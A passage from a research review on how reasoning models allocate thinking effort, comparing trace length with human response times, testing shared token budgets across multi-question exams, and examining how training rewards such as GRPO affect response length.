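De Varda and colleagues conclude that core features of what makes problems complex for people also make them complex for reasoning models. They also think the results challenge the view that human-like thinking requires a system built on explicit symbols. But they don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they told MIT News they still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does.

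### A test on short stories

One simple explanation for such correlations is question length. A long question takes people longer to read, and a model may write more about it because there is more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested 120 people and seven reasoning models on 160 questions and removed the effect of question length, which by itself had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time.

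Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

Arthur chose these story problems because their form does not reveal how hard they are. In syllogisms, form can reveal difficulty. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is easy, while a syllogism that mixes "all" with "some are not" is usually harder. A model might learn to write more whenever it sees the second form, without doing any more work on the problem.

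After the correction for length, the correlations with human time ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Human times vary for many reasons, so no model could predict them perfectly. Arthur estimates that GPT-OSS-120B accounts for about 35% of the variation that the best possible model could explain. Averaging over repeated answers raised the correlation for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, which suggests that studies using one answer per question understate the correlation.

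It is less clear how much of the match comes from reasoning training. The conventional model DeepSeek-V3, told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. R1's was 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The models and people also struggled with the same stories. People chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on questions that R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. Some of these questions may be ambiguous. If so, both people and models spend some of their effort choosing between two equally good explanations, and more thinking would not settle the choice.

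### Three letters and three replies

In 2026, the journal that published de Varda and colleagues' study, PNAS, also published three critical letters, each with a reply.

Marin Dujmović compared a bird and a car to argue that similar behavior does not show a similar mechanism. Both take longer to cover a greater distance, for instance, but one flies and the other drives. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the match as a fact about behavior that is worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda's group places the match at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system spends limited resources, rather than the level of the steps it carries out. This largely concedes Dujmović's point, but the evidence about proportion still holds, because a model could divide its effort sensibly without working anything like a brain.

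Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) pose a greater challenge in their letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, by questioning whether the tokens contribute to the model's answers. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit sums, although people took longer on the double-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from training data in which harder problems came with longer worked examples, so they may reproduce that pattern of length without doing more computation in response to difficulty.

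The accuracy result is limited because models in this line of research already solve all or nearly all of the arithmetic problems, which leaves little or no room for extra tokens to raise their scores there. But shortening or removing the trace could still have lowered accuracy, and on most tasks it did not. For this model, many of the tokens that matched human thinking time therefore seem to have been unnecessary, which makes them a case of overthinking.

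De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects several things that make a problem complex. They compared easier and harder sums, and Hu and Wang later repeated this test at different effort settings. Citing the reply, Hu and Wang also suggest that long traces for "2 + 2" are a floor effect, meaning that a model writes a minimum amount even when there is almost nothing to work out. This would explain how length can follow difficulty despite such examples. However, a floor of several hundred tokens would be the same waste that Chen and colleagues found on simple arithmetic.

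Yueqing Hu's letter questioned whether reasoning traces are faithful. The text of a trace may act as scaffolding that helps the model produce what comes next without representing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful to predict how much thinking a problem requires, and that people who think aloud don't describe their mental processes accurately either. Their reply is reasonable as far as prediction goes, since a misleading trace can still be longer on harder problems. But Hu's objection matters when treating a token as a fixed unit of work, as Palod and colleagues' maze experiment also suggests.

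### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Tianhong Wang then ran an experiment relevant to all three letters. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on every task except ARC. If the match with human thinking time came only from wordiness, changing how much the models write might disrupt it.

The match barely changed. Averaged over the two models, the correlation across the six tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the task and model, but stayed close to the same value across the three settings. (Unlike Arthur, Hu and Wang did not correct for the length of the question, so some of these values may be too high.)

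However, trace length barely changed either. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost the same at high effort as at low effort. The absolute differences were larger on argument logic and relational reasoning, where traces are longer, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang say in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting did not change trace length. By that standard, their main result is weak evidence of what would happen if effort really varied. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, which only weakly favour no effect.

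Hu and Wang interpret the small changes in length differently. They propose that the setting limits how much the model may write, while training determines how it divides tokens among questions. The arithmetic results fit this proposal because a limit would not affect short traces, but they would fit equally well if the setting did almost nothing. Long traces that reach the limit at low effort could distinguish the two explanations, but Hu and Wang do not report any.

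The result may also not hold for other models or harder questions. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) estimates that GPT-5's reasoning cost rises nearly thirtyfold between the minimal and low settings. Arthur found that more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the stories.

The arithmetic problems provide more useful evidence. Hu and Wang compared problems that differ in one respect: addition or subtraction, no carrying or carrying, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. They made these four comparisons for each of the two models, with problems written in figures and in words, for a total of 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. In 47 of the 48 comparisons, the model wrote more on the version that takes people longer.

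This is weaker evidence than 48 separate successes, because the three settings produced nearly the same traces. Some of the comparisons are also easy to pass. A sum with three numbers takes more tokens to write out than a sum with two, even if the model only copies the question and states the answer.

Carrying is a better test because it makes a sum harder without making it longer. People took significantly longer on sums that required carrying when the problems were written in figures, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at all three settings. The two models together wrote somewhat more for carrying in figures, but not significantly (*p* ≈ 0.08). GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model, seems to respond to the structure of a calculation as well as the length of the question, which is hard to explain as general wordiness. This result also weakens Vankov and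 colleagues' comparison of single-digit and double-digit sums, which used only 12 problems and could easily have missed a small difference.

Hu and Wang cite another experiment that counts against the idea that models merely copy the lengths of worked examples. In it, Hu and other colleagues compared reasoning models with "student" models trained to imitate their traces. The average correlation with human time was 0.64 for the original models but only 0.34 for the students. If imitating longer examples for harder problems were enough, the two correlations should have been about the same. Hu and Wang attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, though a student that is less capable than its teacher might also find different problems hard.

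### Noticing difficulty and deciding how long to go on

A model that responds to difficulty as people do might still decide differently when to stop. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) calls the response to difficulty "difficulty registration" and the distribution of further work "deliberation allocation". For example, two students may both find the last question of an exam the hardest, but one leaves it after a minute and the other works on it until the end. If both spend longer on hard questions overall, a correlation across questions cannot distinguish between them.

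To separate the two, Wang reanalyzed de Varda and colleagues' data, together with the human datasets behind them. In the main test, which uses ARC, trace length across puzzles correlated with human response time at 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and at −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models' trace length therefore tracks difficulty to some extent, but much less closely than the average of 0.57 across all seven tasks might suggest.

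Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle with a regression:

log *t* = *α* + *βc* + *β*ₘ(*c* × *m*) + *δ* + *γ* + *ε*

Here *t* is the duration of an attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. *c* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *m* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. *γ* gives each puzzle its own typical duration, *δ* accounts for some models being wordier than others, *α* is a constant and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficient *β* is the difference in duration between successful and failed human attempts at the same puzzle, and *β*ₘ is how much this difference changes for models.

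Wang estimates *β*ₘ at −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since *e*^−0.66 is about 0.52, the ratio of time spent on successful attempts to time spent on failed ones is about half as large for models as for people. If a successful human attempt takes 1.27 times as long as a failed one, a successful model trace would be about 0.66 times as long as a failed one.

Wang also fitted people and models separately, so a puzzle could be hard for one group and easy for the other. The table gives these results as ratios too. A ratio above 1 means successful attempts were longer than failed ones.

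| Task | People, fitted separately | Models, fitted separately | Models' ratio divided by people's, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1.27 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 1.11 (not significant) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Relational reasoning | 1.52 | 1.36 | 0.38 |

On ARC and intuitive reasoning, people's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were shorter. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both groups. The joint fit shows the largest gap on relational reasoning, even though the separate ratios differ by only about 10%.

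This conflict arises because the joint fit uses one measure of each question's typical duration for both groups, and far more of the data come from people. If a question is hard for models but not for people, this measure understates its difficulty for models, so a long failed trace looks like unusual persistence. The relational results are also fragile because each model made only five to eight mistakes. On ARC, the separate ratios imply a gap of 0.60, which is probably a safer estimate than 0.52.

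Another weakness of the ARC results is that the data contain only one attempt per model and puzzle, so the models' ratio compares different models on the same puzzle. If R1 solves a puzzle quickly while QwQ fails after a long trace, the puzzle may simply have been harder for QwQ. Showing that a model persists more when it fails would require repeated answers from that model, like those Su and colleagues collected. Successes were also rare, with 20 in QwQ's 400 attempts and 61 in R1's 298 scored attempts.

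The human data have a similar problem because they do not record who made each attempt. People who solve a puzzle may be more patient or careful in general, so the comparison does not show how one person decides when to give up.

### Giving up and carrying on

Records of people's actions on ARC offer some evidence that some people give up on puzzles. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people apparently stopped early, while others worked at length and still failed. The extra time people spent on successful attempts, compared with failed ones, was also greatest on the hardest puzzles, where giving up is most tempting.

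However, a correct answer requires a finished grid, and filling it in takes time. When Wang adjusted for the number of actions, the time difference between successful and failed attempts fell by about half, from 0.241 to 0.125 log units. Part of the human pattern may therefore come from time spent entering the answer rather than from longer thinking.

The models' failed traces differed from successful ones in content as well as length. Among ARC traces of similar length, failed ones contained more expressions of doubt like "wait" and "hmm". On relational reasoning, failed traces repeated more of their earlier wording. This resembles the unproductive text in earlier studies of overthinking, but hesitation may also simply result from harder problems. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it got relational questions wrong.

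On puzzles of rising size, models wrote less once the puzzles became too hard. This is compatible with the finding above, because a model may write less on very large puzzles than on medium ones and still write more when it fails a given puzzle than when it solves it.

Persistence is not necessarily a fault. Wang uses a standard rule from research on decision-making, which compares the expected benefit of another step with its cost:

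value of continuing = *E*[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)] − *κ*

*V*(*s*ₜ) is the expected value of stopping now and giving the best answer available, *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) is the same value after one more step, and *κ* is the value of the time or computation the step uses. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and another minute of work would raise the chance of success from 40% to 43%. The extra minute would then add 3 points to the expected value. A person who values a minute of their time at 5 points should stop, while a model should continue if generating the equivalent amount of text uses computation valued at only 0.1 points. Both may judge the difficulty correctly and expect the same progress.

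The longer failed traces would be wasteful only if the extra text did little to improve the chance of success. Wang proposes testing this by randomly assigning different token limits to the same model and question, with repeated attempts at each limit.

### What a match with human time can show

A correlation with human thinking time cannot show how many tokens a model should write on a question. Suppose three questions take people 2, 20 and 200 seconds. One model writes 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens on them, and another writes 1,000, 1,100 and 1,210. Both models correlate perfectly with human time on the logarithmic scale that these studies use, although the second writes only 21% more tokens on the hardest question than on the easiest. Making every trace ten times longer would not change either correlation.

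De Varda and colleagues, Arthur, and Hu and Wang therefore test proportion across questions, mainly in its weak form, where harder questions get more tokens. The models pass, though less clearly on ARC than elsewhere. Vankov and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing proportion within one question, because it tests whether the tokens help. Wang's comparison also concerns effort within a question, but it uses only the total length and the final result, so it cannot show when an attempt stopped being worth continuing.

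None of these experiments tests how models divide a limited budget across questions, because the models answered each question separately. Chess players face that problem, because time spent on one move is not available for later ones. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million online games and found that players thought longer in positions where further computation was more beneficial. The relationship was stronger among better players.

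## Several questions in one prompt: joined questions and shared budgets

Tests that ask one question at a time cannot show whether a model trades off one use of tokens against another, because the tokens it uses on one question don't reduce the number available for the next. Putting several questions in one prompt makes this trade-off easier to study. Researchers have done this without a token limit, to see whether token use adds up across questions, and with a limit that all the questions share.

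### Two questions joined together

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that an ideal model's effort should be proportional to difficulty. They define the difficulty of a question *x*, written *κ*(*x*), as the smallest number of basic computing steps in any valid solution. If *C*(*x*) is the average length of a model's traces on *x*, then

*C*(*x*) ≈ *α* *κ*(*x*),

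where *α* is a constant for each model. For most questions *κ* is impossible to calculate in practice, so the researchers test two consequences of the rule. Harder questions should get at least as many tokens as easier ones, and two independent questions joined in one prompt should cost about the sum of their separate costs:

*C*(*x*₁ and *x*₂ joined) ≈ *C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)

Under some further assumptions, the two properties together imply that compute is proportional to the number of steps. For example, three joined two-step questions take six steps, as do two joined three-step questions. If compute adds up across joined questions, three times the compute for a two-step question equals twice the compute for a three-step question, so both use the same compute per step.

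To test the first property, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that repeat an operation 1 to 30 times. Nine of the ten models they tested had a rank correlation of at least 0.967 between the number of repetitions and trace length. The exception was R1-Distill-1.5B, at 0.875 overall and −0.346 on the language questions. The researchers averaged over all 40 questions before calculating the overall figures, so individual questions may follow the pattern less closely. The Decoder's headline *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* is therefore misleading. It reflects a single example in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it.

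The models did worse on the second property. The researchers made 250 pairs from MATH500, each combining questions from two different subjects, and sampled eight responses to each question and each pair. They measured the deviation from the rule as

deviation = Σ |*C*(joined) − (*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂))| / Σ (*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)),

where both sums run over all pairs. A score of 0 means that costs add up exactly. The ten models scored between 0.322 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.528 for R1-Distill-1.5B. AdaptThink and Thinkless, two models trained to control how much they reason, scored 0.327 and 0.339.

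Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would not score 0, because trace length varies between attempts. If the standard deviation of the length is half its mean and both questions in a pair are equally long, chance alone would produce a deviation of about 0.17 with eight responses to each. The models' scores are well above that, but part of their deviation may be due to chance rather than a fault.

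In one pair, the first question asks how many assortments of six cookies can be chosen from three kinds, and the second asks for the remainder of a polynomial division. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 2,177 tokens on the first and 3,547 on the second, and answered both correctly every time. When one prompt joined the two questions, the model averaged only 732 tokens in total and was right 25% of the time. This is underthinking in the sense of too little effort, since the model could solve both questions separately.

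A joined prompt can also shorten traces harmlessly. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 2,973 tokens for a question asked alone to 689 per question when 15 shared a prompt, with minimal effect on accuracy. Under the additive rule, this would be a serious violation, although the model was probably leaving out redundant checks. The rule tests only whether effort is consistent, so a model could also follow it perfectly and still write far too much on every question.

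### Training costs to add up

Zhang and colleagues then trained four models to follow the additive rule. For each pair of questions, they had a stronger model, R1-Distill-14B, write eight responses to each question and eight to the joined version. From the combinations in which all three answers were correct, they picked the one whose joined trace was closest in length to the other two traces combined, and trained the smaller models to imitate it.

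Imitating a stronger teacher could raise accuracy by itself, so the researchers also trained a control version on randomly chosen correct responses. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average over six test sets.

| Model | Average: before | Average: control | Average: additive | AIME24: before | AIME24: control | AIME24: additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.6 | 49.3 | 52.4 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
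| R1-Distill-7B | 61.5 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 43.7 |

The largest gain was 11.2 points, for Phi-4-mini-reasoning on AIME24, but the control also gained 7.5 points there. On average, additive training beat the control by 1.2 to 3.1 points. It also reduced the deviation from 0.528 to 0.314 for the 1.5B model and from 0.423 to 0.328 for the 8B model, about the level of the best untrained models. After additive training, the 1.5B model wrote 4,300 tokens on the cookie and polynomial pair and was right 87.5% of the time.

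The reason accuracy improved is less clear. Responses in these tests were limited to 10,240 tokens, so some of the gain may come from finishing within the limit, as with *SteadyThought*. The study also doesn't test whether a model can choose between questions, since the prompt required it to answer both in order and there was no shared budget to divide.

### An exam with one token budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this choice with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw every question and its point value at once, along with one token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. After the budget ran out, the researchers asked for final answers in a separate step that did not count toward it.

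The best way to take such an exam depends on points and costs together. Suppose a model has 4,000 tokens for three questions and always solves a question once it has spent the tokens required:

| Question | Points | Tokens required | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

If the model works in order, it finishes question 1, runs out of tokens during question 2 and scores 3 points. If it splits the budget equally, each question gets 1,333 tokens, which is enough only for question 3, and the model scores 5. The best allocation is to skip question 1 and solve the other two, which uses 3,500 tokens and scores 15.

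Points per token are a good but imperfect guide. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, a model that started with question 3 would have too few left for question 2 and would score 5, while solving question 2 alone would earn 10. The chance of success matters too. If the model had only a 25% chance of solving question 2, that question would be worth 2.5 points on average, and with the original 4,000 tokens the model should solve questions 1 and 3 instead.

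A real model has to estimate how much of the budget each question will use and how likely it is to answer correctly. Fan and colleagues tested seven models: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 14B, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They built 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions with different point values and in different orders to change one factor at a time.

The model writes a single trace for the whole exam, so the researchers had to work out which tokens belonged to which question. They looked for markers such as "Q3:" and assigned the text between two markers to the earlier question. They treated a question as attempted only if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of text, so that brief mentions wouldn't count.

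They determined the solving order by averaging the starting positions of each question's stretches, weighted by length. If a model mentions question 7 for 20 tokens at position 50 and then works on it for 600 tokens from position 3,000, the average is (20 × 50 + 600 × 3,000)/620, or about 2,905, so the early mention has little effect. The method is approximate because a model can switch questions without writing a marker or compare two questions in the same passage.

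### Reacting to difficulty and planning for it

The table gives the rank correlations of effort and solving order with a question's position, difficulty and points, averaged over the seven models. The correlation between effort and position controls for difficulty, and the correlation between effort and difficulty controls for position.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
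|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the prompt | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order and position in the prompt | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Solving order and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in the order given, and later questions received fewer tokens, especially in long exams. The points each question was worth had almost no effect. The three Qwen3 models departed most from the given order, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.55 between solving order and position, compared with about 0.9 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and both R1-Distill models.

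Harder questions received more tokens, but less consistently as exams got longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to difficulty rather than planning for it. In their view, a model keeps writing when it runs into trouble, without having allocated more tokens to the question in advance. They argue that if the models had planned, the correlation between difficulty and tokens would have stayed the same or grown stronger as the budget got tighter. The comparison with human thinking time involves a similar distinction between registering difficulty and allocating effort.

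That last step is doubtful, because a good planner with a tight budget would often skip the hardest questions, which would also weaken the correlation. The solving order is better evidence. A planner that took difficulty into account would probably leave the hard questions until last, but difficulty had almost no effect on the order in exams of 5 questions (−0.03) and only a slight effect in exams of 20 (+0.18).

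### Were the tokens spent on the right questions?

The models attempted a smaller share of the questions in longer exams. For the five smaller models, the share fell from 80% with 5 questions to 40% with 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20, and 69% of the questions in its longest exams received no tokens. Attempting only a few questions is not necessarily a mistake, because it may also be the best policy under a fixed budget, provided the model chooses the right ones.

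To judge this, Fan and colleagues estimated each question's value per token. They had every model answer each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated

*δ*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / *w*ᵢ if the separate answer was correct, and 0 otherwise.

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of points question *i* is worth, and *w*ᵢ is the number of tokens the model used when it attempted that question separately. If a model attempted *k* questions in an exam, the researchers compared those questions with the *k* questions worth the most points per token and with the first *k* in the prompt.

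In exams of 10 questions with randomly assigned points, arranged from easiest to hardest, 59% of the attempted questions were among those with the highest value per token, the same as if the questions had been picked at random. 76% were among the first questions in the prompt. The 59% is surprisingly low, because a model that started with the easiest questions should have earned many points with few tokens. Perhaps the human difficulty labels are a poor guide to how many tokens the models need, or the random points outweighed the differences in token use.

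In the same exams, the models used 32% of their tokens on questions that they also got wrong with the large separate budget. The share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Part of this is hard to avoid, because a model may have to start a question to find out that it can't solve it. The estimate also relies on one separate attempt per question, so a question that a model solves half the time has a 50% chance of being counted as worth zero. The 32% is therefore only a rough measure of waste, but the chance-level overlap suggests that the models weren't choosing questions by the points they could gain per token.

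### Changing the instructions, the order and the points

Telling the models to plan their token use made them attempt more questions. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions with this instruction and 40% without it, and the share of questions that received no tokens fell from 51% to 32%. A hint that they could skip questions also made them attempt more, but by less. A hint to recheck answers slightly reduced the number attempted.

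Telling the models to plan hardly changed the order in which they solved the questions. The correlation between solving order and position in the prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for the smaller models and rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The smaller models' correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction led them to spread tokens more evenly, which helps only if the additional questions are worth attempting.

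A harsher test put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points, so a model that works in order spends its budget on the questions worth the least. DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored about 16 percentage points lower on average than on the same exams arranged from easiest to hardest, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored about 19 points lower. Both models still largely followed the order of the prompt, with correlations of about 0.6.

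The five smaller models lost at most 2.6 points on average, and three of them gained slightly. Their results also suggest that the points assigned to questions had some effect on them. The next table shows the correlation between solving order and position when the hardest questions came first, by how many points those questions carried.

| Model | Hard questions worth most | All worth the same | Hard questions worth least |
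|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

The questions and their order were the same in all three columns, so only the points can explain the differences. All five models followed the prompt's order least closely when the opening questions were worth least, and Qwen3-32B tended to start with later questions. At least four of these models seem to have responded to points when they rose or fell steadily through the exam, although Fan and colleagues conclude that models adapt little to points. Their conclusion does fit their results with random points.

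Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with splitting the tokens equally among the questions and having a model answer each one separately. Harder questions were worth more points, and the questions came in random order.

| Questions | Models that did better with the shared budget | Average difference in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 7 | +2.6 |
| 10 | 3 of 7 | −0.4 |
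| 20 | 0 of 7 | −5.0 |

With 5 questions, models did slightly better when they could divide the budget themselves, perhaps because they could finish a few questions properly. With 20, every model would have done better by splitting the budget equally, regardless of points or difficulty. The comparison is slightly biased toward the equal split, because its separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with one another.

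The study's main limitation is that its models came from only two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. It also mostly tested mathematics. Fan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four of the models on questions about what short Python programs return. The models solved the questions almost exactly in prompt order (0.99), and effort was again unrelated to points (0.02). But the budget was only 3,000 tokens, about three times what one question typically uses, and this test did not vary the order by difficulty.

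### The same problem in other models

In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. They set each budget at 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such a set without a limit, so the budgets were similarly tight for wordy and concise models.

They also ran each problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, to measure how often the model solved it. From these success rates they calculated the best division of the shared budget. Without tools, the six main models solved an average of 1.16 fewer problems per set than this ideal. At the 80% budget, the shortfall ranged from 10% for GPT-5.5 on mathematics to 59% for GLM-5.2 on abstract reasoning.

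The ideal is somewhat too high because it uses whichever option had the best success rate over only five runs, some of which will have been lucky. At the 80% budget, an equal split beat the models' own allocation for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts). But this comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any successful separate attempt was short enough to fit.

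All six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels, although the problems were in random order. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the tokens, compared with an even share of 16.7%. Seeing six problems at once was apparently not the main difficulty, because when Wang and colleagues showed two models all six but asked them to solve only one, accuracy fell by just 1.1 points on average.

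Models that could use tools and had a budget counted in actions also missed problems that the ideal allocation would have included. At the 20% budget, the most common reason for most models was that they had used their actions on other problems, which accounted for 66% of GPT-5.5's misses and 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's. At the 80% budget, four of the six models most often stopped after partial progress. They had solved these problems when given each one separately, so this looks like too little effort or early abandonment rather than a lack of ability.

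### Committing to a plan beforehand

In all of these tests, a model can change its mind while it works. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested planning by itself. They gave models sets of about 30 problems and half the tokens the same model had used to solve them separately. Before solving anything, the model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and how many tokens each would get. The researchers then scored the plan against the recorded results:

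efficiency = (*V*(plan) − *V*(random)) / (*V*(best) − *V*(random))

*V* is the number of problems solved. A random order has an efficiency of 0 and the best possible plan has an efficiency of 1. For example, if a random order solves 8 problems and the best plan solves 14, a plan that solves 11 has an efficiency of 0.5.

Across 20 models in 30 configurations, average efficiency was 0.10 when only the choice and order of problems mattered. When the planned allocations were binding, it fell to −0.60. In the example, these scores correspond to 8.6 and 4.4 problems solved.

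The random order never had to commit to allocations, so the negative score doesn't mean that the models planned worse than a random planner under the same rules. The binding rule is also strict: if a recorded solution took 2,000 tokens and the plan allowed 1,900, the problem scores zero and still uses up its 1,900 tokens, even though a model that knew its limit might have written less. However, giving each chosen problem an equal share would have recovered 57% of the loss from binding allocations, so the models' own token estimates were often worse than no estimate.

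The researchers also made sets containing only problems the model had already solved, so that a bad choice of problem could not explain a failure. With binding allocations, efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 sets. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) tries to train this skill directly, using sets of three problems that share a budget of 1,024 tokens. Fan and colleagues point out that its models still work through the problems in a fixed order.

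## How training rewards shape the length of reasoning

Most reasoning models learn from a reward that does not favor using fewer tokens. This is one proposed cause of overthinking, and it might also explain why models divide a shared budget badly. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the reward and measuring how trace length and accuracy change on easy and hard questions.

### A reward that ignores length

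Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, write the usual training objective as

accuracy = *E*[1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise],

where *E* is the average over training questions and the model's responses to them. Length does not appear in it. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

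A reward that ignores length does not by itself favor long responses, although *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a reward may be the root cause of overthinking. Suppose a model gets a sum right 99% of the time in 100 tokens. If another 500 tokens of checking raise its accuracy to 99.5%, the reward favors checking, however small the gain. If checking changes nothing, the reward is neutral, so a model that already checks needlessly can continue to do so, but something else must have started the habit.

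A model can have the habit of rechecking its work before reinforcement learning begins. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It already rechecked its work in a fair number of responses, and in one it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but the extra reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

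Training on correctness alone can even make responses shorter. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its average response on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while its accuracy stayed at 88.8%. However, as in the SAGE experiments, training limited the length of responses, here to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, which implicitly penalized longer ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar reduction with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

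A token limit explains Arora and Zanette's results less well. Their models also wrote less on MATH and AIME after training on correctness alone, but the limit was about 32,000 tokens. Arora and Zanette suggest that either the models had previously been trained only to imitate R1, without reinforcement learning, or the training problems were too easy.

Whether responses get longer or shorter may also depend on the stage of training. In work that Hu and colleagues review, responses first become shorter while the model acquires basic skills, then longer as it learns to combine those skills into plans. If so, some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses was useful.

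### The length bias in GRPO

The training algorithm itself may also lengthen responses. In GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model writes a group of *G* responses to each question. The algorithm compares each response's reward *R*ᵢ with the rest of the group to get its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving out a rule that limits large updates, the quantity it maximizes is

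(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ *ρ*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*, and *ρ*ᵢₜ is the new probability of its *t*-th token divided by its old probability. The bias that Liu and colleagues identified comes from the factor 1/|*o*ᵢ|, which divides the advantage of a response among its tokens.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000. Each token of the shorter answer gets a penalty of 0.001, while each token of the longer one gets 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the model away from short wrong answers more strongly than from long ones, so its wrong answers should get longer over many updates. Among correct answers, training favors shorter ones, because each token of a 1,000-token answer gets ten times as much reinforcement as each token of a 10,000-token answer.

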